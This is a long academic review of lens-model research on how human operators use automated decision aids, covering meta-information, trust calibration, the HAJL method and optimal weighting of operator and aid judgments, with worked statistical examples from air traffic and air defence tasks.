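The Expanded Lens Model with Automation, or ELMA, has a place for this step. Baumgart (2012), in *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, developed it both to guide the design of displays and to evaluate them. The model treats the conversion of environmental cues into displayed ones as an automated process that can introduce discrepancies. What the display should contain depends on how much of the judgment the designer wants to support. There are four levels, illustrated here with a display for air traffic controllers:

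- Cue perception: the display presents the cues so that the person can take them in, for instance each aircraft's heading and speed.
- Cue comprehension: it also helps the person grasp what the cues mean, perhaps by drawing where the two aircraft are going.
- Automated assessment: it offers the automation's own judgment, such as the probability of a conflict.
- Explanation of the assessment: it shows how the automation reached that judgment.

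In these terms, the estimate in the hybrid lens model is an automated assessment, and meta-information about how the aid weights its cues helps explain that assessment. ELMA places both on the same scale as simpler display improvements. Its measures also come from regressions and correlations. They cover the person's achievement, consistency and task knowledge, the automation's potential and accuracy, and the environment's predictability.

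Baumgart applied the model to two tasks. In one, people used heading and speed to judge the probability of an air traffic conflict. In the other, people judged the quality of care for a population of patients with high blood pressure. The cues were outcomes, such as blood pressure, and processes, such as the medications prescribed.

In both tasks, participants with support for cue comprehension had significantly higher achievement than those with support only for cue perception. The difference came mainly from consistency and less from task knowledge. Participants seem to have had broadly similar ideas of what mattered with either display, but to have applied them more consistently when the display did some of the interpretation. If the operator in the last example went from a consistency of 0.80 to 0.95 with the same flawed weights, achievement would rise from 0.48 to 0.57, about as much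 as it would from averaging with the poor aid. Presenting the cues more clearly is therefore a serious alternative to adding an automated estimate.

In the hypertension task, participants agreed with one another significantly more when they had support for perception or comprehension than when they had an automated assessment. This was less expected, since the assessment gave everyone a common estimate. Participants may have differed in how much they relied on it. Two operators who use the same weights with a consistency of 0.80, and whose random errors are unrelated, will have an agreement of 0.64. If both receive the good aid from the previous example, but one copies it while the other ignores it, their agreement falls to 0.57, assuming their shared weights have a G of 0.75, as before. The regression with a separate weight for the aid could test this explanation by showing whether w varied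 widely between participants.

Noise in the readings affects the aid as well as the operator, who cannot tell from a probability alone whether the readings behind it were steady or erratic. *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013) reports an experiment in which 32 participants judged the probability of a conflict between aircraft from noisy sensor data that the automation also used. Achievement improved for all participants once they had the automation's information. It was significantly higher among those whose display also showed how variable the cues were than among those who saw only the automation's probability.

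## What happens when the aid is poor, and does information about the aid help?

Bass and colleagues gave participants information about the sensor readings, while Seong and Bisantz gave theirs information about the aid. Seong and Bisantz were concerned that people who lose trust in an aid after a malfunction may ignore it altogether, even though someone who knew how it worked might still be able to use it.

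### An experiment with good and poor aids

In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, participants identified aircraft with the help of an aid that varied in quality. Some also received meta-information based on the lens model. The researchers' note in the Brunswik Society's newsletter says this information was meant to help participants understand the aid's inner workings. The researchers calculated lens model parameters from the judgments and assessed how much participants trusted the aid.

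They found that:

- The quality of the aid significantly affected both performance and trust.
- Participants with meta-information did significantly better than participants who had only the aid, on all the lens model parameters.
- The benefit of meta-information grew as the aid got worse.
- Trust followed the quality of the aid more closely when participants had meta-information.

The note and the article's abstract give the direction of these effects but not their size. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so achievement could have improved slightly or a lot.

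Seong and Bisantz conclude that people can compensate for a poor aid when they have information about it. They base this on comparing people who had both the aid and the information with people who had only the aid. An air force deciding whether to install a mediocre aid would also want to know how both groups compare with people who have no aid.

### Why the benefit might grow as the aid gets worse

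Information about an aid could help in several ways, which would lead to different results. The operator from the earlier example achieves 0.48 alone, and the good aid achieves 0.76. A very poor aid with the right cue weights but a consistency of only 0.375 would achieve 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. The table shows the operator's achievement before and after receiving information about the aid.

| Without information, the operator | With information, the operator | Good aid | Very poor aid |
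|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid | Copies it only if it is the better judge | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.30 → 0.48 |
| Ignores the aid | Copies it only if it is the better judge | 0.48 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Averages its estimates with their own | Still averages, but has learned the right cue weights | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

Seong and Bisantz found that information about the aid helped participants most when the aid was poor. If uninformed participants had mostly ignored the aid, the information should have helped most when the aid was good. Participants therefore probably gave a poor aid too much weight when they were uninformed, or learned something about aircraft from the description of the aid. This is a little surprising, because the researchers had said they were worried that people would ignore aids.

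The improvement in all the parameters also fits learning about the task better than it fits a simple decision to stop using the aid. An operator who learns the right weights improves in both consistency and linear knowledge. An operator who just stops copying the very poor aid becomes more consistent (from 0.375 to 0.80), but their linear knowledge falls from 1 to 0.75, because the aid had the right weights. If the aid were consistent but wrongly weighted, dropping it would raise linear knowledge and lower consistency. The exception would be an aid that was both erratic and wrongly weighted, because dropping it could improve both.

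An experimenter could test this by removing the aid afterwards. Operators who had learned the right weights would achieve 0.64 alone, while those who had learned only when to disregard the aid would return to 0.48.

### The parts of cognitive feedback

Whether people learned about the aid or about the task matters because of earlier research on cognitive feedback. In most learning experiments, participants receive outcome feedback, meaning that they make a judgment and then find out the right answer. Cognitive feedback describes relationships across many cases, and researchers divide it into three parts:

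- Task information describes how the cues relate to the criterion, for example that heading is twice as good a sign of hostility as speed.
- Cognitive information describes the person's own judgments, for example that they have been giving speed more weight than heading.
- Functional validity information describes the match between the two, for example the person's achievement or linear knowledge.

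In 1992, Balzer, Sulsky, Hammer and Sumner found that task information was the necessary part of cognitive feedback. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with the same task and 323 undergraduates. One group received task information, another cognitive information, a third both, and a fourth all three parts of the feedback. Within each group, half the participants saw numbers and text and half saw graphics, and half received an augmented version of the feedback instead of the typical one, making sixteen conditions of about twenty people each.

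Performance again improved only when participants received task information. The format of the feedback and the amount of elaboration made little difference to participants' judgments or their reactions to the feedback. With about 160 people in each group of both comparisons, the study would probably have detected a large effect.

This result makes sense because someone who learns that they give speed twice the weight of heading cannot tell from that alone whether it is a mistake. They need to know the correct weights for the environment, and once they do, a description of their own weights may add little.

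Meta-information about an aid can belong to two categories in this scheme. The aid's cue weights are cognitive information about the aid, but if they match the environment's weights, as the noisy aid's did, they are also task information. Balzer and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit may have come from the task information. An experimenter could test this by adding a group that receives the environment's weights but no information about the aid. If that group did as well as the group with meta-information, knowledge of the aid would be unnecessary for accurate judgment, although it might still improve trust.

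An aid with the wrong weights would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because a description of its weights would not teach participants how to judge aircraft.

People also have to be able to use task information. In the same Brunswik Society newsletter, Chasseigne describes a 1997 experiment with Mullet and Stewart in which adults of different ages learned to predict a value from three cues. When higher readings on one cue meant lower values, older participants did much worse than younger ones. Explaining the relationship helped the 65- to 75-year-olds more than the 76- to 90-year-olds, who could not apply what they had been told. Most watch officers are younger than these participants, but an operator with six aircraft on the screen may also know a rule and fail to apply it.

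### Learning about an aid from results

If operators learned the truth about each aircraft, they might work out how good the aid was and not need meta-information. Newell and Shanks report in the Brunswik Society's newsletter that people learning to use four cues did better with task information than with outcome feedback alone. In a follow-up experiment where the cues and the criterion were on the same dimension, the group with only outcome feedback improved so much that the difference largely disappeared. Newell and Shanks think a shared dimension lets people see directly whether they are relying on a cue too much or too little, which is much harder when one quantity is in knots and the other is a degree of threat.

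When an aid and its operator both estimate the probability of attack, the aid's estimate is a cue on the same scale as the operator's judgment. A confident warning about an aircraft that turns out to be an airliner is then plainly wrong. Operators should therefore find it easier to learn from results about the aid than about speed or altitude.

An operator needs many cases to learn from experience how good an aid is. Suppose an operator keeps perfect records of 30 aircraft. An aid with a true achievement of 0.76 could easily show a correlation anywhere between 0.55 and 0.88 in those 30 cases, and an aid with a true achievement of 0.48 could show anything from 0.14 to 0.72. These ranges overlap so much that the operator might not be able to tell which aid they had. In air defence, operators may also never learn what an aircraft was, or learn it only for the ones they challenged. A designer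 who has tested the aid on thousands of recorded tracks can give operators the figure.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an automated aid's failures changed participants' trust more than its successes did. The 75 participants did 40 trials of a memory task in which they had to pick out an image they had seen before. On each trial, they chose an image, received the aid's recommendation and then made a final choice.

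If failures lower trust more than successes raise it, people could come to distrust an aid that is better than they are. For example, if each failure lowered trust by three points and each success raised it by one, trust would hold steady only for an aid that was right 75% of the time. An aid that was right 70% of the time would steadily lose the trust of an operator who was right only 60% of the time. Displaying the aid's accuracy might counteract this, because the figure does not drop sharply after one bad recommendation.

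### When the aid's accuracy changes

However, an accuracy figure from earlier testing can be out of date. Suppose an aid has been right in 180 of its first 200 cases, and then a sensor fault reduces its accuracy to 60%. After another 20 cases, its overall accuracy will still be about 87%. A figure based only on the last 20 cases would respond faster but would be less reliable, since an aid with a true accuracy of 60% can score 40% or 80% by chance over so few cases. A designer therefore has to balance reliability against how quickly the figure reflects a fault.

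*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, examines how performance feedback affects people's confidence in themselves and their trust in automation whose reliability changes. Feedback that showed operators only the aid's mistakes could lead them to take over tasks that they do even worse than the aid.

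### The cause of a failure

Bisantz and Seong had earlier studied whether the cause of an aid's failures affects people's trust in the aid and their use of it. They reported the experiment in a conference paper, *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), and in a journal article in 2001. The results gave some support to the factors in their theoretical framework, but they do not establish that every difference in cause changes what operators do.

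The cause of an aid's errors should matter because it affects which cases the aid gets wrong. If ten of a hundred aircraft are hostile and a random fault makes the aid wrong about five of the hundred, each hostile aircraft has a 5% chance of being missed. If an enemy has tampered with the data so that all five errors fall on hostile aircraft, the aid misses half of them. The aid is right 95% of the time in both cases, so an operator who knew only its accuracy would have no warning of the tampering. If the cause is a broken altitude sensor, the operator can still use the aid's estimate for aircraft whose altitude hardly affects it.

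The experiment also demonstrated the use of an empirically developed trust scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues had worked on such a scale at Buffalo for the US Air Force, as described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). They started from the words people associate with trust and distrust, whereas earlier questionnaires had drawn their questions from theory. Researchers can use a rating scale to compare trust between conditions, but they can't tell from an overall score what kind of failure a person expects. An operator who fears sabotage and one who thinks the aid is a little erratic could give the same score but should behave differently.

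In a later flight-simulator study by Gontar, Homans and colleagues, pilots who experienced a cyber-attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system than pilots who did not. They also paid less attention to the basic flight instruments. Warning pilots about a possible attack seemed to reduce several of these effects. The warning gave them a possible explanation before anything went wrong, although it did not tell them how the aircraft's systems worked.

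### Other kinds of information about an aid

Later experiments tried several simpler kinds of feedback, with mixed results. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) asked participants to make 20 hiring decisions and predict how well candidates would perform, with the option of using a formula. Some participants learned how accurate their own predictions had been, some how accurate the formula's had been, and some both. The feedback had no significant effect on how much they used the formula. Twenty cases is a small sample, and participants learned how well the formula did but not necessarily why.

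A 2025 experiment, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, tested system transparency and trust calibration feedback. Participants managed missions of uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Each participant used the system with both low and high transparency, and some also received the feedback. If their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. With higher transparency, participants were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, decided faster, and reported a lower workload. The feedback did not improve their use of the advice or add to the benefit of transparency.

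The message was a warning to be careful and contained no new facts about the vehicles or the advice. Balzer and colleagues' participants who learned only about their own judgments, not about the task, were in a similar position. In both experiments, people seem to have needed information they could use to judge the next case, and a reminder that their judgment might be off was not enough.

Explanations do not always help either. In a task designed by Smith, Noble and Clegg, participants manoeuvred to find out which of six ships was behaving in a hostile way. An aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also read an explanation of why. People often followed the aid, which made them faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any aspect of performance.

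The effect may have been small because this aid was a good one. Seong and Bisantz found that meta-information helped least when the aid was best. The kind of explanation also differed. A statement about one ship justifies one recommendation, whereas a description of the cue weights applies to every case and might let the operator anticipate the aid's mistakes.

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) presents a more serious challenge. It compared the effects of making a prediction model interpretable with those of outcome feedback. Interpretability produced no robust improvement in trust, while outcome feedback had a larger and more reliable effect. Both had only modest effects on people's performance. These results count against the assumption that people will make much better judgments once they can see how a model works. They do not directly contradict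 Seong and Bisantz, whose main claim about trust was that it followed the aid's quality more closely, since people who understand a poor aid ought to trust it less.

### Lasting effects and trained operators

Seong and Bisantz's results do not show whether the benefit would last after the meta-information was removed. Participants might keep some of the benefit if they had learned the right cue weights, but they would lose it immediately if they had to consult the meta-information for every aircraft. An experimenter could test this by having participants return a week later to judge new aircraft without the meta-information.

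The cue weights people learn can also become outdated. An opponent who notices that operators watch for low, fast aircraft will start to fly differently, and operators who still rely on the old weights will then make errors. Bisantz wrote in the Brunswik Society's newsletter that her group was studying how people adapt when the relationship between cues and criterion changes, and how different forms of cognitive feedback affect that adaptation.

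Trained operators might benefit less than novices from task information. The operator in the table who averaged their judgments with the very poor aid gained about 0.08 from learning the right weights. An experienced operator whose linear knowledge was already 0.95 would gain only about 0.02. But experience with aircraft does not teach an operator how a new aid works, so trained operators would still have reason to want to know its accuracy and typical errors. Task information would then be most useful to novices, and information about the aid most useful to experts.

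Time pressure could reduce the benefit for both, because an operator has to read and apply meta-information while aircraft are moving. Leonard Adelman and his students at George Mason University studied time pressure in a simulated air defence task for teams. They report in the same newsletter that the reward structure did much more than features of the interface to keep decisions accurate under high time pressure. Maintaining accuracy meant that operators made fewer decisions and sent each other less information. A test of meta-information under realistic conditions would therefore have to count the aircraft that operators did not judge, as well as measure the accuracy of the judgments they completed.

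## Do operators learn from an automated judge, and can they predict it?

Seong and Bisantz found that information about an aid helped people judge aircraft, but their results don't show whether participants had learned about the aid or about aircraft. The engineers Ellen Bass and Amy Pritchett developed a method that measures these two kinds of learning separately. Their 2008 paper, *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, demonstrates the method (HAJL) with an air traffic task. HAJL treats the aid as a second judge of the same cases.

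### From two people to a person and an aid

HAJL adapts a method for studying interpersonal learning that Hammond, Wilkins and Todd published in 1966. Bass explains in the Brunswik Society's newsletter that the earlier research examined how people learn from the environment, from another person, and about how that other person makes judgments.

People can learn about a colleague without learning from them, and vice versa. An officer may discover exactly how a colleague uses speed and conclude that the colleague is wrong. Another may pick up better habits from a colleague without being able to predict what they would say about the next aircraft.

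When an aid replaces one of the two people, only the operator can compromise, because a fixed algorithm produces the same estimate whatever the operator thinks. A fixed algorithm is also easier to learn about than a person whose judgments vary from day to day. But while the operator can ask a colleague for reasons, they can get reasons from an aid only if the designer has provided a display to show them.

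### Three phases

HAJL keeps the three phases of the interpersonal research:

- Training: the person learns to judge the criterion without the aid.
- Interactive learning: the person judges each case alone, then sees the aid's judgment and gives a revised one.
- Prediction: the person judges each case and also predicts what the aid's judgment will be.

The second phase provides the unaided and aided judgments that the hybrid lens model needs, both for the same aircraft. The third phase tests how understandable the aid is.

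### Conflict, compromise and adaptation

Suppose an operator watches an approaching aircraft and estimates the probability of a conflict at 30%. The aid then shows its estimate of 70%, and the operator revises their own to 50%.

The conflict on this trial is the 40 points between the operator's first judgment and the aid's. The compromise is the 20 points that the operator moved, or half the distance. The operator's error fell from 30 points to 10 if the true probability was 60%, but rose from 10 points to 30 if it was 20%. Compromise therefore measures the aid's influence, and the analyst has to check separately whether the move improved the judgment.

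The fraction moved is a poor measure when the two judges nearly agree. If an operator starts at 68%, the aid gives 70%, and the operator revises to 66%, the operator has moved 100% of the distance in the wrong direction, but a two-point change is not a strong rejection of the aid. Over a whole session, the analyst can use correlations instead, as elsewhere in the lens model. A low correlation between the operator's first judgments and the aid's judgments indicates conflict, and a higher correlation after revision indicates compromise.

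Correlations also don't show constant differences between judgments. If an operator's first judgment of every aircraft is 20 points below the aid's, the correlation between them is still 1. An analyst who wants to know whether an operator will object to an alert needs both the correlation and the size of the disagreement.

Operators adapt over many trials. *Human-automated judgment learning* (2002), a conference paper on alerting systems, describes adaptation as a change the person makes with respect to both the aid and the environment. Researchers can look for it in the operator's first judgments, because these come before the operator sees the aid's estimate. If these judgments start to resemble the aid's, the operator has adopted some of its way of judging. The operator has learned something useful if the judgments also become more accurate.

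An operator can compromise a great deal without adapting. Someone who copies the aid on every trial but never changes their first judgments will be no better than before if the aid breaks down. Another operator might adapt so well that, by the end of the phase, little conflict remains and they hardly revise their judgments. If the analyst recorded only the final judgments, both operators would appear to agree with the aid.

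### Actual and assumed similarity

Bass and Pritchett (2009), in *Human–Automated Judgment Learning*, add actual and assumed similarity to these measures. In the prediction phase, the analyst has three numbers for each aircraft: the operator's own judgment, the aid's judgment, and the operator's prediction of the aid's judgment. Each pair has a correlation:

- Actual similarity is the correlation between the operator's judgments and the aid's.
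- Assumed similarity is the correlation between the operator's judgments and their predictions of the aid's.
- Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the operator's predictions and the aid's actual judgments.

An operator who believes the aid judges just as they do will give the same number for their own judgment of each aircraft and for their prediction of the aid's judgment. Assumed similarity is then 1, and predictive accuracy equals actual similarity.

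The lens equation for two judges also applies to predictive accuracy, with the operator's predictions in place of their judgments. G is then high if the operator has a correct idea of how the aid weights the cues, and Rs is high if they apply that idea consistently. An operator could know that the aid puts twice as much weight on heading as on speed, but still predict its judgments badly because they misjudge headings on the display.

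### Judging whether two aircraft will come too close

In Bass and Pritchett's experiment, participants watched a cockpit traffic display with their own aircraft at the centre. Yoon and colleagues, who later re-analysed some of the data with a neural network, describe the task. The participant's aircraft flew straight and level at 30,000 feet and 400 knots. An intruder at the same altitude came from one of six relative directions, at a speed between 300 and 500 knots. After 15 to 30 seconds, the participant had to judge the probability that the intruder would come within 5 nautical miles.

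The answer was a probability because the sensors had errors, with standard deviations of 15 knots in speed, 3 degrees in heading, and about a quarter of a nautical mile in sideways position. A heading error of 3 degrees puts an aircraft about 1.6 nautical miles off its expected track after 30 miles, nearly a third of the 5-mile limit. The experimenters could calculate the true probability from the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the known distribution of errors, so participants' achievement did not depend on whether a particular intruder actually came within the limit.

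Bass and Pritchett modelled the judgments with two cues that they derived from the raw readings, one for the distance at which the intruder was expected to pass and one for the noise in its predicted position. Both affect the probability that the intruder comes within 5 nautical miles. If it is expected to pass 3 miles away, that probability is 84% when the standard deviation of the distance is 2 miles and 67% when it is 4 miles. For an intruder expected to pass 7 miles away, the same increase in noise raises the probability from 16% to 31%. A participant who estimated the distance perfectly but ignored the noise would give answers that were too extreme.

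There were 16 participants. They worked in sessions of 45 trials, with up to 180 trials in each phase. The experiment crossed two factors, each of which varied between participants:

- Sensor noise during training, which could affect how well participants learned the task.
- Information on the display about the aid's strategy, meaning how it arrived at its judgments.

Noise in training could help, because people who have practised with noisy readings know how far to trust them. It could also do harm, because it makes the task harder to learn. A meta-analysis that Christopher Anderson and Thomas Stewart describe in the Brunswik Society's newsletter supports Brehmer's finding that noise makes people less consistent. Information about the aid's strategy serves the same purpose as Seong and Bisantz's meta-information did in aircraft identification.

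The task was hard for the participants, and their low achievement during training left plenty of room to learn from the aid. In the first session, two of the six participants whose data Yoon and colleagues re-analysed appeared to treat a larger passing distance as a sign that a conflict was more likely. All six were engineering undergraduates, so their results are weak evidence of how air traffic controllers or pilots would perform.

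### What participants learned from the aid

Participants learned from the aid over time, according to Bass and Pritchett. In an earlier note in the Brunswik Society's newsletter, Bass reported that they also showed a statistically significant tendency to compromise with it over time. They may have compromised more because they had come to trust the aid. Better first judgments would suggest that they had learned to do the task, though some of that improvement could still have come from practice. The experiment varied only training noise and display content, so it had no comparison group that kept judging alone.

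Displaying the aid's strategy affected both conflict and compromise. It could affect compromise because a person who can see the basis for an estimate has more reason to accept or reject it. Conflict, however, concerns the judgment a participant makes before seeing the aid's. If the strategy information appeared only with the aid's estimate, it could have changed conflict only through what participants remembered from earlier aircraft, which would mean they had learned something from the display and applied it to new cases.

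Bass and Pritchett do not list a corresponding effect of sensor noise during training among their main findings, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. When two groups of eight participants are compared, the difference between them must be about 1.5 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. A training programme could have a valuable effect much smaller than that.

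The later experiment by Bass and colleagues also tested information about the aid's strategy, but the advantage they report came with information about noise in the cues. This fits the task, because an operator who knows that the readings are erratic can move an estimate towards the middle even without knowing how the aid works.

In the original experiment, men judged significantly better than women before participants saw any output from the aid, but the difference disappeared once they could see it. An aid can narrow differences between people simply because they all receive the same estimate, and weaker judges have more to gain from it. The gender difference itself should be treated with caution, because such findings can depend on the method of analysis. In *Comparing three methods of measuring human judgment performance*, Bass and Rudra (2002) tested for effects of gender, noise and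 experience in a simulated conflict prediction task. Which effects were significant depended on whether they used judgment analysis or one of two versions of signal detection theory, which scores people on the conflicts they detect and the false alarms they raise.

The methods can give different results because they count different errors. If someone overestimates every probability by 20 points, their estimates correlate perfectly with the true probabilities, but they will raise many false alarms. Bass and Rudra advise analysts not to rely on a single measure.

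Group averages can also be misleading in an experiment on compromise. If one participant copies the aid and another ignores it, they move halfway to the aid's judgment on average, although neither participant compromised. Bass and Pritchett therefore report individual as well as group results.

### Does skill help people understand an aid?

Participants who made better judgments about the aircraft also predicted the aid more accurately. Bass's 2002 note reports this only as a trend, while Bass and Pritchett list it among the results of their 2008 article. The two publications appear to describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. With 16 participants, the correlation between skill and predictive accuracy has to be at least about 0.50 to reach significance, and an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to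 0.80.

If the relationship is real, people may need to understand a task before they can understand an aid that performs it. A person who knows why passing distance matters may notice more quickly how the aid uses it. But the relationship could also arise among people who know nothing about the aid. If the aid is accurate, good judges already give answers similar to the aid's, so they can predict it well by repeating their own answers.

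To see how large this effect could be, suppose environmental predictability is 0.90 and the aid weights the cues correctly with a consistency of 0.95. In the table, skilled participants have a linear knowledge of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.90, and unskilled participants have 0.70 and 0.60. "Repeats own judgment" means the participant assumes the aid agrees with them. "Knows the aid's weights" means they predict from those weights, with the same consistency as in their own judgments. All other errors are unrelated.

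| Participant | Achievement | Actual similarity | Assumed similarity | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, repeats own judgment | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Skilled, knows the aid's weights | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unskilled, repeats own judgment | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Unskilled, knows the aid's weights | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

When participants predict the aid by repeating their own judgments, the skilled participant's predictive accuracy is 0.81 and the unskilled participant's is 0.40. An unskilled participant who knows the aid's weights understands the aid far better than the skilled participant who repeats their own judgments, but predicts it less accurately. Using predictive accuracy alone to measure understanding would therefore rank these two participants in the wrong order.

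Consistency also links skill and prediction. The two participants who know the aid's weights understand it equally well, but one predicts it at 0.86 and the other at 0.57 because the second is less consistent and makes more random errors. People who pay close attention to the display are likely to do well at both tasks, even if skill at one doesn't improve the other.

Working out how the aid judged might also have improved participants' own judgments, because they could have used its method. This is possible if the researchers measured skill after the interactive phase, but not if they measured it during training, before anyone had seen the aid.

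In Bass's note, participants tended to think that their judgments were closer to the aid's than they were. This is some evidence for repetition, since we would expect it if they used their own judgments to predict the aid's. It is not conclusive, because an operator's mistakes can also make assumed similarity exceed actual similarity. If an operator misreads a heading, the mistake affects both their own judgment and their prediction, but not the aid's judgment. Someone with a consistency of 0.80 who used exactly the aid's weights, and knew it, would have an assumed similarity of 1 and an actual similarity of 0.76.

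A fairer sign of understanding is predictive accuracy that exceeds actual similarity, since a person who only repeats their own judgments cannot achieve this. With a good aid and a skilled operator, however, there is little room for predictive accuracy to be higher. In the table, the comparison is 0.86 against 0.81. Yoon and colleagues mention that Bass and Pritchett fitted their models of the prediction phase to 45 trials, and with so few trials a true correlation of 0.80 could easily come out at 0.66 or 0.89.

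Testing operators with an aid that uses the wrong weights would give a clearer answer. Suppose an operator has perfect linear knowledge and a consistency of 0.90, while the aid has linear knowledge of only 0.60 and a consistency of 0.95. If the operator assumed that the aid agreed with them, their predictions would correlate 0.51 with its judgments. If they had learned its actual weights, the correlation would be 0.86. Skilled operators could no longer predict the aid accurately just by relying on their own judgment, so if they still predicted it better than others after allowing for their greater consistency, that would be evidence that skill helps people understand an aid. This case also matters in practice, because operators most need to anticipate an aid's judgments when the aid is likely to be wrong.

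### Predicting a computer that people have never used

Participants in the air traffic experiment had seen many of the aid's judgments before they predicted any. Even before seeing any output, though, people have ideas about how computers decide. English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked 2,664 people in six experiments to predict the decisions of human and computer judges in legal cases (*Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*).

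In the first four experiments, a bus had killed a woman's dog, and participants predicted whether a judge would find the Blue Bus Company responsible. The evidence was either statistical or from witnesses. In one version, either the company owned 85% of the buses in the area, or a witness who was right 85% of the time said that the bus was blue. Participants thought a guilty verdict was more likely with witness evidence than with statistical evidence, and more likely when the judge was a computer than when it was a person.

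One of these experiments also asked some participants how likely they themselves would be to convict. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.36 for the participants themselves, 4.61 for another human judge and 5.30 for the computer. The computer's rating was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants seem to have expected another person to decide much as they would, and a computer to convict more readily.

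The researchers originally predicted that people would think computers less sensitive than humans to the kind of evidence. The first four experiments did not support this, but the fifth did. Its 707 participants read about a taxi that had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital. They expected a human judge to give more weight to a witness than to statistics, but a computer to treat the two alike. The sixth experiment replicated the effect, but found that it disappeared when the story was accompanied by cartoon images, as it had been in the earlier experiments. These expectations are probably not firmly held, since they changed with the illustrations.

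These results do not necessarily contradict those of Bass and Pritchett, whose participants overestimated how similar the aid was to them, because the measures differ. Assumed similarity is a correlation, so it is still 1 if a person predicts that a computer's rating will be one point above their own in every case. A person can therefore believe that computers convict more readily and still show high assumed similarity. Believing that a computer ignores the difference between witnesses and statistics would lower assumed similarity, because that belief concerns the weights on the evidence.

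The legal cases also involved no real computer judge, so the predictions could not be right or wrong. They show what people might expect of an aid before they use one. An air defence operator who believes that computers treat all evidence alike might expect an aid to ignore sensor noise, even if its designer had programmed it to allow for noise. In HAJL, operators make predictions only at the end, when their answers reflect both prior beliefs and experience with the aid. A short prediction session before the interactive phase would provide a baseline for measuring what each operator learned about the aid.

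## How close do operators with aids come to the best possible combination?

An operator who can predict an aid's judgments still has to combine them with their own. To measure how well operators do this, an analyst needs a benchmark, which is the highest accuracy that any combination of the two sets of judgments could reach. Comparing operators with this benchmark is a stricter test than asking whether the aid helped, because an operator can do better with an aid than without one and still fall far short of the benchmark.

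### The best weighted sum

Suppose the operator and the aid both estimate how likely each aircraft is to be hostile. Let h be the operator's achievement before seeing the aid's estimate, a the aid's achievement, and r the correlation between the two sets of judgments. (In the hybrid lens model these are rse, rme and rsm.) With every variable on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the combined judgment is u·Ys + v·Ym. The analyst looks for the weights u and v that bring it closest to the criterion. This is a regression with two cues, so its residual is uncorrelated with both of them, which gives two equations:

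h = u + v·r

a = u·r + v

Their solution is:

u = (h − a·r) / (1 − r²) and v = (a − h·r) / (1 − r²)

The squared correlation between the best combination and the criterion is u·h + v·a, or:

R² = (h² + a² − 2·h·a·r) / (1 − r²)

The table shows the result for an operator with an achievement of 0.6 and an aid with an achievement of 0.7.

| Correlation between operator and aid (r) | Best weight on operator | Best weight on aid | Achievement of best combination | Achievement of simple average |
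|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.86 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The best combination falls from 0.92 to 0.70 down the table because the two judgments become more alike, even though neither judge gets worse. The last column shows that operators whose information differs from the aid's can average the two judgments and do almost as well as the best combination. When the judgments are very similar, averaging is worse than copying the aid.

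In the bottom row, r equals h/a and the best weight on the operator is zero, because anything valid in the operator's judgment is already in the aid's estimate. The operator's contribution depends on having valid information that the aid's estimate lacks. An operator with an achievement of 0.3, whose judgments were uncorrelated with the aid's estimates, would raise the pair's achievement to 0.76. That is a larger gain than the operator in the table could provide with an achievement of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8 with the aid.

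The lens model explains how an operator can end up in the bottom row. If an aid weights the raw cues perfectly and applies the weights without error, its achievement, a, equals Re. An operator who uses only the same cues, with no unmodelled skill, has an achievement, h, of G·Re·Rs, and their agreement with the aid, r, is G·Rs. So r equals h/a however knowledgeable and consistent the operator is. The operator can contribute only if they have information that the aid lacks or the aid has flaws that they do not share.

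The benchmark also applies to the earlier operators who averaged their judgments with an aid's. Averaging was as good as any fixed weighting when the aid was poor, but when the aid was good, even the best fixed weights would hardly have improved on copying it.

An operator could exceed the benchmark by changing the weights from case to case, relying less on the aid for the kinds of aircraft it tends to misjudge.

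### Yes-or-no decisions

Many aids say only "hostile" or "friendly", and operators often have to answer in the same way. Signal detection theory treats such a decision as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a cutoff. The evidence varies around one average for friendly aircraft and around a higher average for hostile ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An analyst can estimate it from the hit rate (the share of hostile aircraft that the judge calls hostile) and the false-alarm rate (the share of friendly aircraft that the judge calls hostile):

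d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. An aid that correctly identifies about 93% of hostile aircraft and about 93% of friendly aircraft has a d′ of 1.475 + 1.475 = 2.95. An operator who correctly identifies 84% of each has a d′ of about 2.

If the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the best combination adds the two strengths of evidence, each multiplied by its own sensitivity. The averages for hostile and friendly aircraft are then d′₁² + d′₂² apart, and the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives the combined sensitivity:

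d′² = d′₁² + d′₂²

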